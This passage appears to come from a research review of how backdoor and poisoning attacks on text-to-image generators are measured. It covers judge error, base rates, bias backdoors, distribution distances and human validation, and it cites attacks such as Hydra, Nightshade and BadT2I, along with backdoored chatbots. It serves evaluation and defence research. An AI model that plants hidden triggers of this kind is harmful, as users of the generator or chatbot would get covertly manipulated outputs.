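Applying the top-hat figures to the clean model gives an impossible corrected rate of −15 per cent. LLaVA reported a hat in 6.9 per cent of the clean model's pictures, but if it wrongly counted 18 per cent of hatless pictures, it should have reported hats in at least 18 per cent. The mismatch probably arises because the 500 checked pictures came from a backdoored model, whose failures may include caps and half-formed hats. A clean model's pictures of Einstein rarely contain anything so ambiguous. Researchers should therefore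 check pictures from both models and estimate LLaVA's errors separately for each.

### What a base rate contains

The base rate of 0.143 for branded food and drink includes both brands that clean Stable Diffusion drew and CLIP's false alarms, in unknown proportions. Suppose CLIP recognises 95 per cent of real brands. If it never makes a false alarm, clean Stable Diffusion draws a brand in 15 per cent of pictures. If it wrongly detects a brand in 14.3 per cent of unbranded pictures, the clean model may never draw one.

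The text-encoder attack raises the true rate from 15 to 93 per cent in the first case and from 0 to 91 per cent in the second. The attack is strong in both cases, but the ratio is 6.15 in the first and undefined in the second. A person could determine which case applies by looking at perhaps 100 of the clean model's pictures that CLIP labelled as branded, plus a sample of the ones it did not.

A better judge reduces false alarms, but it doesn't reduce the number of logos that a clean model actually draws. If a clean model draws them often, the researcher could choose a target that the generator has never seen, such as one of the logos invented by Jang and colleagues.

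### Bias backdoors

Some targets occur so often without a backdoor that no single picture is evidence of an attack. For example, a picture of an old doctor is a normal response to a prompt about a doctor. A bias backdoor changes how often such attributes appear, so detecting it requires comparing frequencies.

The next table gives Naseh and colleagues' results on a fast version of SDXL for five targets, all with the trigger words "doctor" and "reading".

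| Target | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) | Difference (points) | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top hat | 2.72 | 53.07 | 50.4 | 52% |
| Bald, with a red tie | 1.23 | 36.40 | 35.2 | 36% |
| Woman | 11.15 | 68.88 | 57.7 | 65% |
| Dark skin | 13.22 | 72.25 | 59.0 | 68% |
| Old | 59.28 | 78.47 | 19.2 | 47% |

The backdoor added fewer percentage points for age than for any other target, although a success rate of 78.47 per cent makes age look like the easiest. The gain was small partly because the clean model already drew an old doctor in most pictures, leaving fewer to change. As a share of those remaining pictures, the increase was larger for age than for baldness and a red tie. Naseh and colleagues suggest that gender and skin colour showed the largest increases because the generator had seen more such pictures in its original training. They also note that five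 targets are too few for a general conclusion.

A feature's natural frequency also determines how many pictures a test needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 90 independent pictures from each model for age and about ten for dark skin.

Measuring similarity to the prompt does not help detect the backdoor's effect, because a picture of an old doctor matches the prompt as well as a picture of any other doctor. For the backdoor that produces dark-skinned doctors in Stable Diffusion 2, the average CLIP score was 20.1 with the backdoor and 20.2 without it. General surveys of bias can also miss the effect. Naseh and colleagues ran OpenBias, a program that uses language models to propose possible biases and look for them in a model's pictures, on about 22,000 images. Race did not rank among the strongest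 biases it found. An effect that appears only with certain words barely changes the results of such a survey, just as it barely changes the averages for clean prompts.

### When the target is a mood

Huang and colleagues studied a vaguer target, the emotional tone of a picture. Their method makes ordinary pictures slightly more negative or positive by changing facial expressions, posture or background. It works on every prompt, without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. But measuring its effect poses the same problem as measuring the effect of a backdoor with an emotional target.

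They generated each picture with and without the alteration from the same seed, placed the two side by side, and asked LLaVA whether the right-hand one was more positive, more negative or similar. As a control, they gave LLaVA pairs of unaltered pictures. For SDXL, each control pair was two copies of the same picture, and the similarity scores of exactly 1 suggest that the same was true for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

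| Generator | Right-hand picture | More negative (%) | More positive (%) | Same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Unaltered | 14.4 | 6.7 | 78.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Made more negative | 80.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| SDXL | Unaltered | 1.7 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| SDXL | Made more negative | 35.1 | 33.4 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | Made more positive | 2.8 | 60.9 | 36.3 |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effect is far larger than the judge's error. When Huang and colleagues instead added negative words to the prompt, the rate was 89.1 per cent, which serves as a ceiling. The increase from the alteration was 88 per cent of the difference between the control rate and that ceiling.

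The SDXL results are harder to interpret. The control compared each picture with itself, so the 46.9 per cent of answers that were "more positive" are errors by the judge, LLaVA. The success rate of 60.9 per cent for positive pictures is only 14 points above this error rate. Huang and colleagues attribute the 46.9 per cent to SDXL's tendency to draw cheerful pictures. SDXL may well have this tendency, but it wouldn't explain a difference between identical pictures. LLaVA may instead favour the right-hand picture or the first option in the question, which was "more positive". Swapping the pictures would test for the first preference, and changing the order of the options would test for the second.

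Identical pictures are also too easy a control, because the judge can answer "same" when it detects no difference, but has to find some emotional meaning in the change once the pictures differ. When Huang and colleagues made images from FLUX more negative, the share that LLaVA labelled "more positive" also rose, from 21.2 to 34.4 per cent, while "same" fell from 70.8 to 0.2 per cent. FLUX is a newer generator. A better control would change the picture by a similar amount in a random direction. The attack's effect would then be the increase in "more negative" answers over that control.

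Huang and colleagues also showed 24 people pairs of original and altered pictures in random order. The participants chose the altered picture as the more negative one in 67.3 per cent of cases and the original in 8.9 per cent, and were unsure about the rest. Because the order was random, a preference for one side can't explain the result. This makes it better evidence than LLaVA's answers, although it comes from a small group.

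### Comparing whole distributions

A success rate counts each picture as a success or a failure and ignores any other change. *Awakening the Hydra* defines a successful backdoor more broadly, by the distribution of pictures the model generates. This distribution should be close to the target concept's when the trigger is present and close to the clean model's when it is absent. Testing this requires a measure of distance between distributions.

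If a judge can sort the pictures into categories, the simplest choice is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the shares of the two models' pictures in category i. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no category in common. For the negative pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the changes in the three categories are +65.8, +6.1 and −71.9 points, so the distance is 0.719. It is larger than the 65.8-point rise in "more negative" answers because it also includes the 6.1 points that moved the opposite way. The distance therefore measures how much the pictures changed, and a researcher still needs the separate rates to see in which direction.

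Categories should combine attributes, because a backdoor can change how often attributes occur together without changing how often each occurs. Suppose that half of the doctors a clean model generates are women, and half of each sex wear glasses. In the backdoored model, every woman wears glasses and no man does. The shares of women and of glasses are still 50 per cent, so testing each separately would find no change. With four combined categories, the shares go from 25 per cent each to 50 per cent women with glasses, 50 per cent men without glasses and zero for the other two, and the distance is 0.5.

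Two finite samples almost never have exactly the same shares, so the measured distance is above zero even for identical models. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. For each prompt, a program randomly decides whether to swap the labels "clean" and "backdoored" on the two sets of pictures. It swaps all the pictures of a prompt together because they are not independent. It then recalculates the distance and repeats the process several thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 99 per cent of the recalculated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

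When no list of categories is adequate, the comparison can use image features, such as CLIP vectors. One measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here the function k measures how similar two pictures are, x and x′ are different pictures from one model, and y and y′ are different pictures from the other. If the models draw the same kinds of picture, pictures from different models are on average as similar as pictures from the same model, and the result is close to zero. Kernel Inception Distance is a version of this measure. The researcher should calculate it separately for each prompt and then average the results, because a pooled score, like FID, would ignore which prompt produced each picture.

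A backdoor may also reduce the variety of a model's pictures. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Vice and colleagues planted backdoors to push a model's bias to an extreme, assuming that a stronger bias leaves a smaller range of possible outputs. For example, a backdoored model might produce an old doctor in 80 per cent of pictures, but always the same man in the same room. The success rate would miss this loss of variety, but comparing the average similarity within each model's pictures would detect it.

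The distribution of rates across individual prompts is also worth reporting. If every prompt had the same 80.8 per cent chance of producing a dark-skinned doctor in each picture, most prompts would produce 13 to 19 in 20 pictures. A group of prompts that produced only two or three would mean that the trigger fails with certain wordings.

Naseh and colleagues compared distributions inside the generator. They used a program to sort the latents for 100 prompts with both trigger words and 100 with only the noun into two clusters. For the dark-skinned doctor, 70.2 per cent of the triggered prompts fell into the second cluster with the backdoored model and 58.7 per cent with the clean one. With 100 prompts per model, chance could produce a gap of that size. The gap was wider for the top hat, at 53.8 against 37.9 per cent, but the shares for the two clusters add up to only about 71 and 77 per cent,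 so it is unclear what they measure. Cluster numbering is also arbitrary, so unless the program sorts both models' latents together, one model's second cluster may not correspond to the other's.

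## How the measures are validated, and where they disagree

Two judges can produce very different success rates from the same pictures, so researchers need to validate the judges too. They can compare a judge's verdicts with people's, test it on pictures whose content they already know, compare it with a measure that works differently, or run it twice on the same pictures. A judge can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a judge that misses every small logo will miss them again on a second run, so its results will be repeatable but wrong when tested on pictures known to contain small logos.

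### People and CLIP on the same models

*Awakening the Hydra* reports human and CLIP-based rates for the same models. Eight attackers in turn planted backdoors in one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each backdoor redirected one concept to another, such as sunglasses to a sandwich. People then judged whether 100 randomly chosen pictures per model matched the intended concept, with one annotator per picture. The intended concept was the target for triggered prompts and the ordinary concept for clean ones. The CLIP-based measure counted a picture as correct if its CLIP similarity to the text was above a threshold. The table gives the results for 500 backdoors per model, with prompts from MS-COCO.

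| Attack | Success, people (%) | Success, CLIP (%) | Clean accuracy, people (%) | Clean accuracy, CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 98.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| BAGM | 73.3 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 34.2 |
| Nightshade | 71.7 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 34.2 |
| Rickrolling | 62.3 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| EvilEdit | 25.8 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0 | 1.2 | 53.3 | 32.5 |

Hydra is the paper's own attack. Nightshade, presented by Shan, Ding and colleagues in 2024, is an older method for poisoning training pictures so that a chosen word produces the wrong object. The Nightshade figures here come from the retest, so they don't show how people judged the original attack.

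Human and CLIP measurements of attack success never differ by more than 6.5 points, but their measurements of clean accuracy differ by 43 points on MS-COCO prompts for BAGM, the branded-picture attack of Vice and colleagues. CLIP's similarity threshold could produce this gap. If BAGM's pictures still show what the prompt asked for but match the caption slightly less well, many can fall below the threshold even though a person still sees the right object. With prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, the two clean accuracies for BAGM were 58.3 and 55.8 per cent, so validating the threshold on LAION alone would not have revealed the disagreement on MS-COCO.

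People and CLIP can report similar success rates yet disagree about individual pictures. If two judges see the same pictures and count shares a and b of them as successes, the share on which they agree is at least |a + b − 1| and at most 1 − |a − b|. For Hydra, that gives 95 to 98 per cent agreement. For BAGM, the range is 50 to 96 per cent, so agreement could be excellent or barely better than chance. Publishing the picture-by-picture counts would show how often they agreed.

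*Awakening the Hydra* cannot report agreement between raters, because no two people judged the same picture. The samples are also small. A rate of 73.3 per cent from 100 pictures has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the human ratings can't distinguish BAGM from Nightshade. All 24 of EvilEdit's figures are the same across the three sources of prompts, which suggests that someone measured them once and copied them.

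The small samples matter most where people and CLIP disagree about which of two attacks is better. This happened with two reduced versions of Hydra, one without its special training and one with a random trigger. The version with the random trigger scored higher with people, at 92.5 per cent against 85.0, but the version without special training scored higher on CLIP, at 91.7 per cent against 81.7. With 100 pictures per version, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the human scores about one time in eleven, so the disagreement could disappear with more ratings.

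Human ratings are also easier to get right for some targets than for others. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only ten poisoned samples and succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and reports that a human evaluation supports its effectiveness. When an ordinary word such as "cat" appears in the prompt, the attack replaces the whole picture with a target such as a solid colour or a chessboard, which raters are unlikely to mistake for a cat. Agreement between people and a program on such targets is good evidence about that attack, but it would not show that the program can find a small logo on a cup.

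### Why 90 per cent agreement can mean little

*PEPPER*, which presents a defence against backdoors, measured how often CLIP-based scores and GPT-4o agreed with human judgments on 200 pictures. Three annotators independently decided whether each picture contained the attacker's target, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer. The paper concluded that vision-language models are reliable evaluators for the task.

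Three annotators per picture are a clear improvement on one, because a single slip no longer decides the answer. But the pictures came from models with the defence switched on. If the defence worked, few of them contained the target, and percentage agreement is then a weak test. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

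The expected agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept its overall share of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The next table shows kappa for three imaginary judges, each tested on 200 pictures.

| Pictures with the target | What the judge does | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always answers "no" | 90% | 0.00 |
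| 20 | Finds 10 targets and reports 10 that aren't there | 90% | 0.44 |
| 100 | Finds 90 targets and reports 10 that aren't there | 90% | 0.80 |

All three judges agree with people equally often, but the first is useless, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge is reliable. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and it is lower than the raw agreement rate in Naseh and colleagues' comparison of LLaVA with a person. For dark skin, the two agreed 97.6 per cent of the time, and kappa works out at 0.88. For the top hat, the figures are 90.4 per cent and 0.75.

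The judge's sensitivity is also uncertain when few pictures contain the target. If only 20 of *PEPPER*'s 200 pictures had contained it, an estimated sensitivity of 90 per cent would have had a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 140 pictures with the target, and estimating specificity to the same precision would take a similar number without it. Choosing the pictures so that both groups are large enough requires no more labelling than choosing them at random.

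An automated detector should be judged against how often people agree with each other. Jang and colleagues found that people confirmed 85 per cent of their logo detector's successes. The detector would be about as good as another person if two people also agreed on only about 85 per cent of such logos, but if two people nearly always agreed, the figure would point to real errors by the detector. A majority vote doesn't show how often people agreed, because it counts a vote of two to one the same as three to none.

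*The Invitation Trap* (2026), a study of backdoors in text chatbots, used a fuller validation design. People rated a random tenth of the logs, following the same instructions as the language-model judge. The paper reports Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, for agreement among the people, and Cohen's kappa for agreement between their majority vote and the judge. Both were high for attack success and for accuracy without the trigger. The raters worked blind, but they were the paper's own authors, so unlike outside raters, they knew what a successful attack was supposed to look like.

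Reporting which way the judge errs is also useful. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes an audit of 40 cases for each of three attacks on chatbots. The cases for the third attack contained 600 responses, and the annotators agreed with the automatic judge on 577 of them (96.2 per cent). The judge missed 20 successes and gave only three false alarms, so the automatic count was about 3 points too low in that sample. A reader can correct for this error, but could not tell its direction from the agreement rate alone.

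The same audit found perfect agreement on the 40 cases for the first attack, but the 95 per cent interval for the true agreement extends down to 91 per cent. The two annotators split the cases between them, so this study, like *Awakening the Hydra*, does not measure how often people agree with each other.

### Pictures with known answers

A researcher can also test a measure on sets of pictures whose correct score is known in advance. The measure should give a success rate near zero for pictures that the clean model draws from ordinary prompts, and near 100 per cent for pictures that it draws from the target text. A person still needs to check both sets, because a clean model sometimes draws the target, such as a Starbucks cup, when the prompt doesn't mention it, and sometimes leaves it out when the prompt does.

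*Token by Token, Compromised* used clean pictures in this way in the largest of these human evaluations, which collected 48,000 judgments to check success rates produced by the language model Gemini. For each scenario, raters saw 1,000 pictures from clean prompts and 1,000 from triggered prompts in random order, each with a question such as "Does this image show the anarchy symbol?" The 48,000 judgments equal 24 passes through a set of 2,000 pictures.

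Mixing in clean pictures makes the ratings much easier to interpret. A clean model has little reason to draw an anarchy symbol, so a "yes" about a clean picture is nearly always a mistake, whether it comes from a rater or from Gemini. The raters also can't assume that the target is present, whereas those in Jang and colleagues' check knew they were looking for a hidden logo.

Mixing the two sets in known proportions tests the range in between. As the share of pictures with the target grows, the measured success rate should rise linearly from f, the judge's false alarm rate, to h, the share of real targets it recognises. The table shows the expected success rate for h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the values of two other measures for the same mixtures. The last column uses a separate sample of clean pictures as its reference set.

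| Pictures with the target | Success rate | Target CLIP score, from floor (0%) to ceiling (100%) | MMD², as a share of its highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD², grows with the square of the share of pictures that contain the target, so an attack that works half the time scores a quarter of the maximum. FID behaves in much the same way because it squares the difference between averages. The z-score for text embeddings does too, because when half of the prompts converge on the target, both prompts converge in only a quarter of the pairs. A reader who took "a quarter of the maximum" to mean "a quarter of the pictures" would therefore underestimate the attack's success rate by half. The total variation distance rises in direct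 proportion to the share.

In the 50 per cent row, the judge's two kinds of error cancel exactly, so the success rate is correct. A validation that used only this mixture would not reveal the errors. Testing at several proportions, or at least at both ends of the range, would reveal them.

These mixtures contain only complete successes and complete failures, while a real backdoor also produces smudged logos and animals that are half dog and half cat. To find how small a logo the judge can detect, a researcher could paste one into clean pictures at decreasing sizes and record the width at which the judge misses half of them. If that width is 40 pixels and the backdoor usually draws logos 30 pixels wide, a low success rate is due more to the judge missing logos than to the backdoor failing to draw them.

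The clean model can also be used to check a threshold. *Awakening the Hydra* defines its CLIP threshold as the 25th percentile of similarities from clean generations. A quarter of those pictures should therefore fail, so the clean model's accuracy should be about 75 per cent. Its published accuracies are 95.9, 95.3 and 94.4 per cent. If the researchers instead set a separate threshold from each model's own clean pictures, every model should score about 75 per cent, but the published values range from 15.8 to 95.9. The threshold must have come from other pictures or followed a different rule. Until that is clear, the human columns are safer to rely on.

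Repeating the judgment on the same pictures separates random errors from consistent ones. If a judge gives the opposite of its usual answer with probability e each time, two readings of a picture differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If the two readings differ on 10 per cent of pictures, e is therefore about 5 per cent. Averaging several readings reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct consistent ones, such as logos that the judge misses every time. Only comparing the judge's answers with people's answers or with known answers can reveal those.

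### Five attacks in three different orders

Lin and colleagues measured five object-replacing attacks with an image classifier, GPT-4o and the target CLIP score, so their benchmark is the best one for checking whether different measures agree. The next table gives GPT-4o's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the lowest and highest possible share of the other details preserved in the pictures where the attack succeeded. The calculation assumes that every picture counts equally and that both rates describe the same pictures.

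| Attack | ASR (%) | Preservation rate (%) | Details kept in successful pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.80 | 5.50 | 2–6 |
| Textual inversion | 88.70 | 30.34 | 21–34 |
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 76–100 |
| DreamBooth | 51.30 | 60.22 | 22–100 |
| BadT2I | 40.30 | 82.19 | 56–100 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

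where n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Between the classifier and GPT-4o it is 0.9. With five attacks, that value has only one possible meaning, which is that two neighbouring attacks have changed places and the rest of the order is the same. Between the target CLIP score and GPT-4o it is −0.3.

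The classifier's results closely match GPT-4o's even though the classifier recognises only about half of the objects in pictures from clean prompts. Missing half of the targets for every attack would halve every success rate but leave the order of the attacks unchanged. GPT-4o's rates run from 40 to 97 per cent, so the classifier's errors would have to differ a great deal between attacks to change that order. The agreement is therefore decent evidence for the order of the attacks but no evidence for their actual success rates.

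A classifier's errors probably differ somewhat between attacks. A classifier that assigns one label to each picture identifies a cat more easily when it fills the frame than when it sits on a crowded sofa next to a laptop. Rickrolling discards the scene and leaves the cat, while BadT2I keeps most of the scene. This would help explain why BadT2I's success rate is lower with the classifier (24.8 per cent) than with GPT-4o (40.3 per cent).

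The CLIP score conflicts with both because the target text describes the rest of the scene as well as the cat. Rickrolling's triggered pictures score 23.88 against the target text, while its pictures from clean prompts score 27.02 against their own text. GPT-4o detects the cat in almost all of the triggered pictures, so the lower score probably comes from a poorer match with the rest of the target text. An attack can therefore rank above others on success and below them on CLIP even when both measures are correct.

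Ishikawa (2025), in *Human Preference Aligned Concept Customization Benchmark via Decomposed Evaluation*, found a similar problem with pictures that combine several subjects a user has taught a generator. Existing measures were either too narrow or too general to match people's preferences. The paper proposes having a multimodal model judge finer aspects separately. For backdoors, scoring the target and the scene separately also shows which of them caused a low total.

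Failed attempts raise the preservation rate, because an attack that does nothing leaves the scene intact. This partly explains why the rank correlation between success and preservation is −0.7 across the five attacks. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I's preservation rate rises to 91.96 per cent while its success rate falls to 8.30 per cent. The last column of the table removes this effect as far as the published rates allow. When the attacks succeed, EvilEdit keeps at least three quarters of the details and textual inversion keeps about a third at most, so EvilEdit certainly ranks higher under those assumptions. DreamBooth could be anywhere from poor to perfect. GPT-4o's logs should contain the answers needed to replace these ranges with exact values.

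Five attacks are too few to conclude much from the correlations alone. Five items have 120 possible orders, and if the two orders were unrelated, chance would give a correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 of them (about 4 per cent) and −0.3 or less in 41 (about a third). CLIP and GPT-4o disagreed about these five attacks, and the missing scenes offer a good explanation, but the correlation of −0.3 doesn't show that they tend to disagree in general.

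Rank correlations can also exaggerate a disagreement. The FID and LPIPS rankings of five attacks by their damage to clean prompts have a correlation of only 0.2. But DreamBooth is far behind the other four on both measures, and the FIDs of those four are within 1.6 points of one another, so most of the apparent disagreement is about the order of nearly equal attacks.

None of these comparisons includes human judgments. The abstract of the benchmark's final version describes the unified evaluation with a multimodal model but mentions no check against human raters, and the table of released results has no human ratings. *PEPPER* reports a favourable result for GPT-4o, which is some reassurance, but it used different pictures and asked only one question, about the target, so its result does not cover the preservation rate. Having people label about 300 of the benchmark's pictures, chosen to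 include enough successes and failures, would give usable estimates of GPT-4o's error rates on the benchmark's success question.

### One backdoor, four success rates

BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor shows how far a result can move when other researchers repeat it.

| Who tested it | Stable Diffusion version | Judge | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 1.4 | Two-class classifier trained for dogs and cats | 65.8 |
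| Lin and colleagues | 1.5 | Image classifier | 24.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.5 | GPT-4o | 40.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2.0 | GPT-4o | 8.3 |

Sampling noise is much too small to explain the differences. Zhai and colleagues used 1,000 triggered captions, which gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The benchmark's success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, so they probably also come from 1,000 pictures each.

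The second and third rows describe the same attack on the same version of the generator. If both judges saw the same pictures, the 15.5-point difference is entirely due to the judge. The first and third rows differ in more than the judge. Lin and colleagues retrained the backdoor on a newer version of the generator and generated new pictures. The criterion also changed, because GPT-4o could answer "no" to a picture with neither animal, while the two-class classifier had to choose one.

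Judge error could explain part of that drop. If the original classifier was exactly 90 per cent accurate, the true rate behind its 65.8 per cent could be as low as 57 per cent. That is still 17 points above GPT-4o's figure, so judge error could explain the rest only if GPT-4o missed many cats. The new training run, the newer version or the new prompts probably contributed as well.

Weaker training overall is an unlikely explanation, because BadT2I's other backdoors had higher success rates in the benchmark than in the original paper. The rate for style backdoors was 60 to 76 per cent in the paper and 91.3 per cent in the benchmark. For patch backdoors, it was 88.5 to 98.8 per cent in the paper and 99.6 per cent in the benchmark. The difference probably comes from something specific to replacing objects, either in the training or in what the judges count as a cat.

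The last row shows that changing the generator can affect scores more than changing the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge both times, BadT2I's score fell by 32 points when the generator changed from version 1.5 to 2.0. DreamBooth's fell from 51.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the drops were smaller for Rickrolling (96.8 to 83.7) and EvilEdit (61.1 to 52.6). Version 2.0 has a different text encoder, and training settings that suit one version may not suit the other.

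The attacks kept the same order after the change, except that BadT2I and DreamBooth swapped the last two places, which again gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Two of the results for version 2.0 need checking, however. Textual inversion has the same success and preservation rates as a patch attack, and EvilEdit has exactly 76.60 per cent for both clean accuracy and preservation. EvilEdit's match could be a coincidence, but a copying error is at least as likely.

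Running the original two-class classifier on the benchmark's pictures would take little work and would distinguish between most of these causes. A result of about 65 per cent would mean that the judge explains the drop, while about 40 per cent would mean that the backdoor itself is weaker in the benchmark.

### When two success rates are comparable

Two success rates can be compared only if they count the same kind of event. In *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models, the judge counted 84.0 per cent of the triggered answers to one set of 50 harmful requests as violations. Excluding hollow answers, which appeared to comply but provided nothing of substance, lowered the rate to 64.0 per cent. A rival attack with a published rate of 70 per cent could be weaker or stronger than this one, depending on whether its rate included hollow answers.

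An attack can be counted as successful even when the target is not recognisable in the image, as when a mermaid logo appears as a green disc with no legible mermaid. A paper could report two rates, one for images that show any sign of the target and one for images in which an ordinary viewer would recognise it.

A success criterion can also be too narrow. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* discusses a test of backdoored language models that counted only one fixed refusal as a success. The test missed refusals worded differently, even though a normal model would have answered the question. The post instead sorts answers into several categories. Narrow criteria are a particular problem when evaluating defences. If a defence turns a Starbucks cup into a cup with a garbled logo, a strict detector no longer detects the attack, but the user still doesn't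 get the plain cup of coffee that the clean model would have drawn.

The unit of counting can have an even larger effect. Suppose a backdoor has an independent 40 per cent chance of succeeding in each picture. If each prompt produces four pictures and counts as a success when at least one of them does, the backdoor succeeds for 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent, of prompts. *Awakening the Hydra* instead averages the success rate over each attacker's backdoors and then over the eight attackers, so every attacker counts equally.

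Even with the same criterion and unit, a comparison of two attacks is fair only if the judge's error rates are similar for both. For example, attack A might succeed in 60 per cent of pictures and leave a lone cat in the frame, which the judge recognises 95 per cent of the time. Attack B might succeed in 80 per cent but put the cat in a busy scene, where the judge recognises it only 60 per cent of the time. With no false alarms, the measured rates would be 57 and 48 per cent, and the weaker attack would appear stronger. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on pictures from each attack, even when they use the same judge for both.

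Comparing attacks with different kinds of target is even harder, because the evaluation model often changes with the target. *Tuning Just Enough* evaluated whole scenes by asking BLIP questions and styles with a fine-tuned CLIP. In that study, a difference between two style attacks is therefore easier to interpret than one between a style attack and a scene attack.

Finally, results can be compared only if the attacks were set the same task. In *Awakening the Hydra*, human raters found no successes for VillanDiffusion, although detectors elsewhere caught it easily because it reliably produced its fixed picture. In the retest, it had to redirect between 50 and 500 concepts, each to its own target, in a model that eight attackers altered in turn. Rickrolling's success rate in the same setting was 62.3 per cent with MS-COCO prompts and 500 backdoors, compared with 96.8 per cent when Lin and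 colleagues planted a single backdoor. These low rates help show how backdoors interfere with one another, but they do not show that either attack is weak when its backdoor is the only one in the model.
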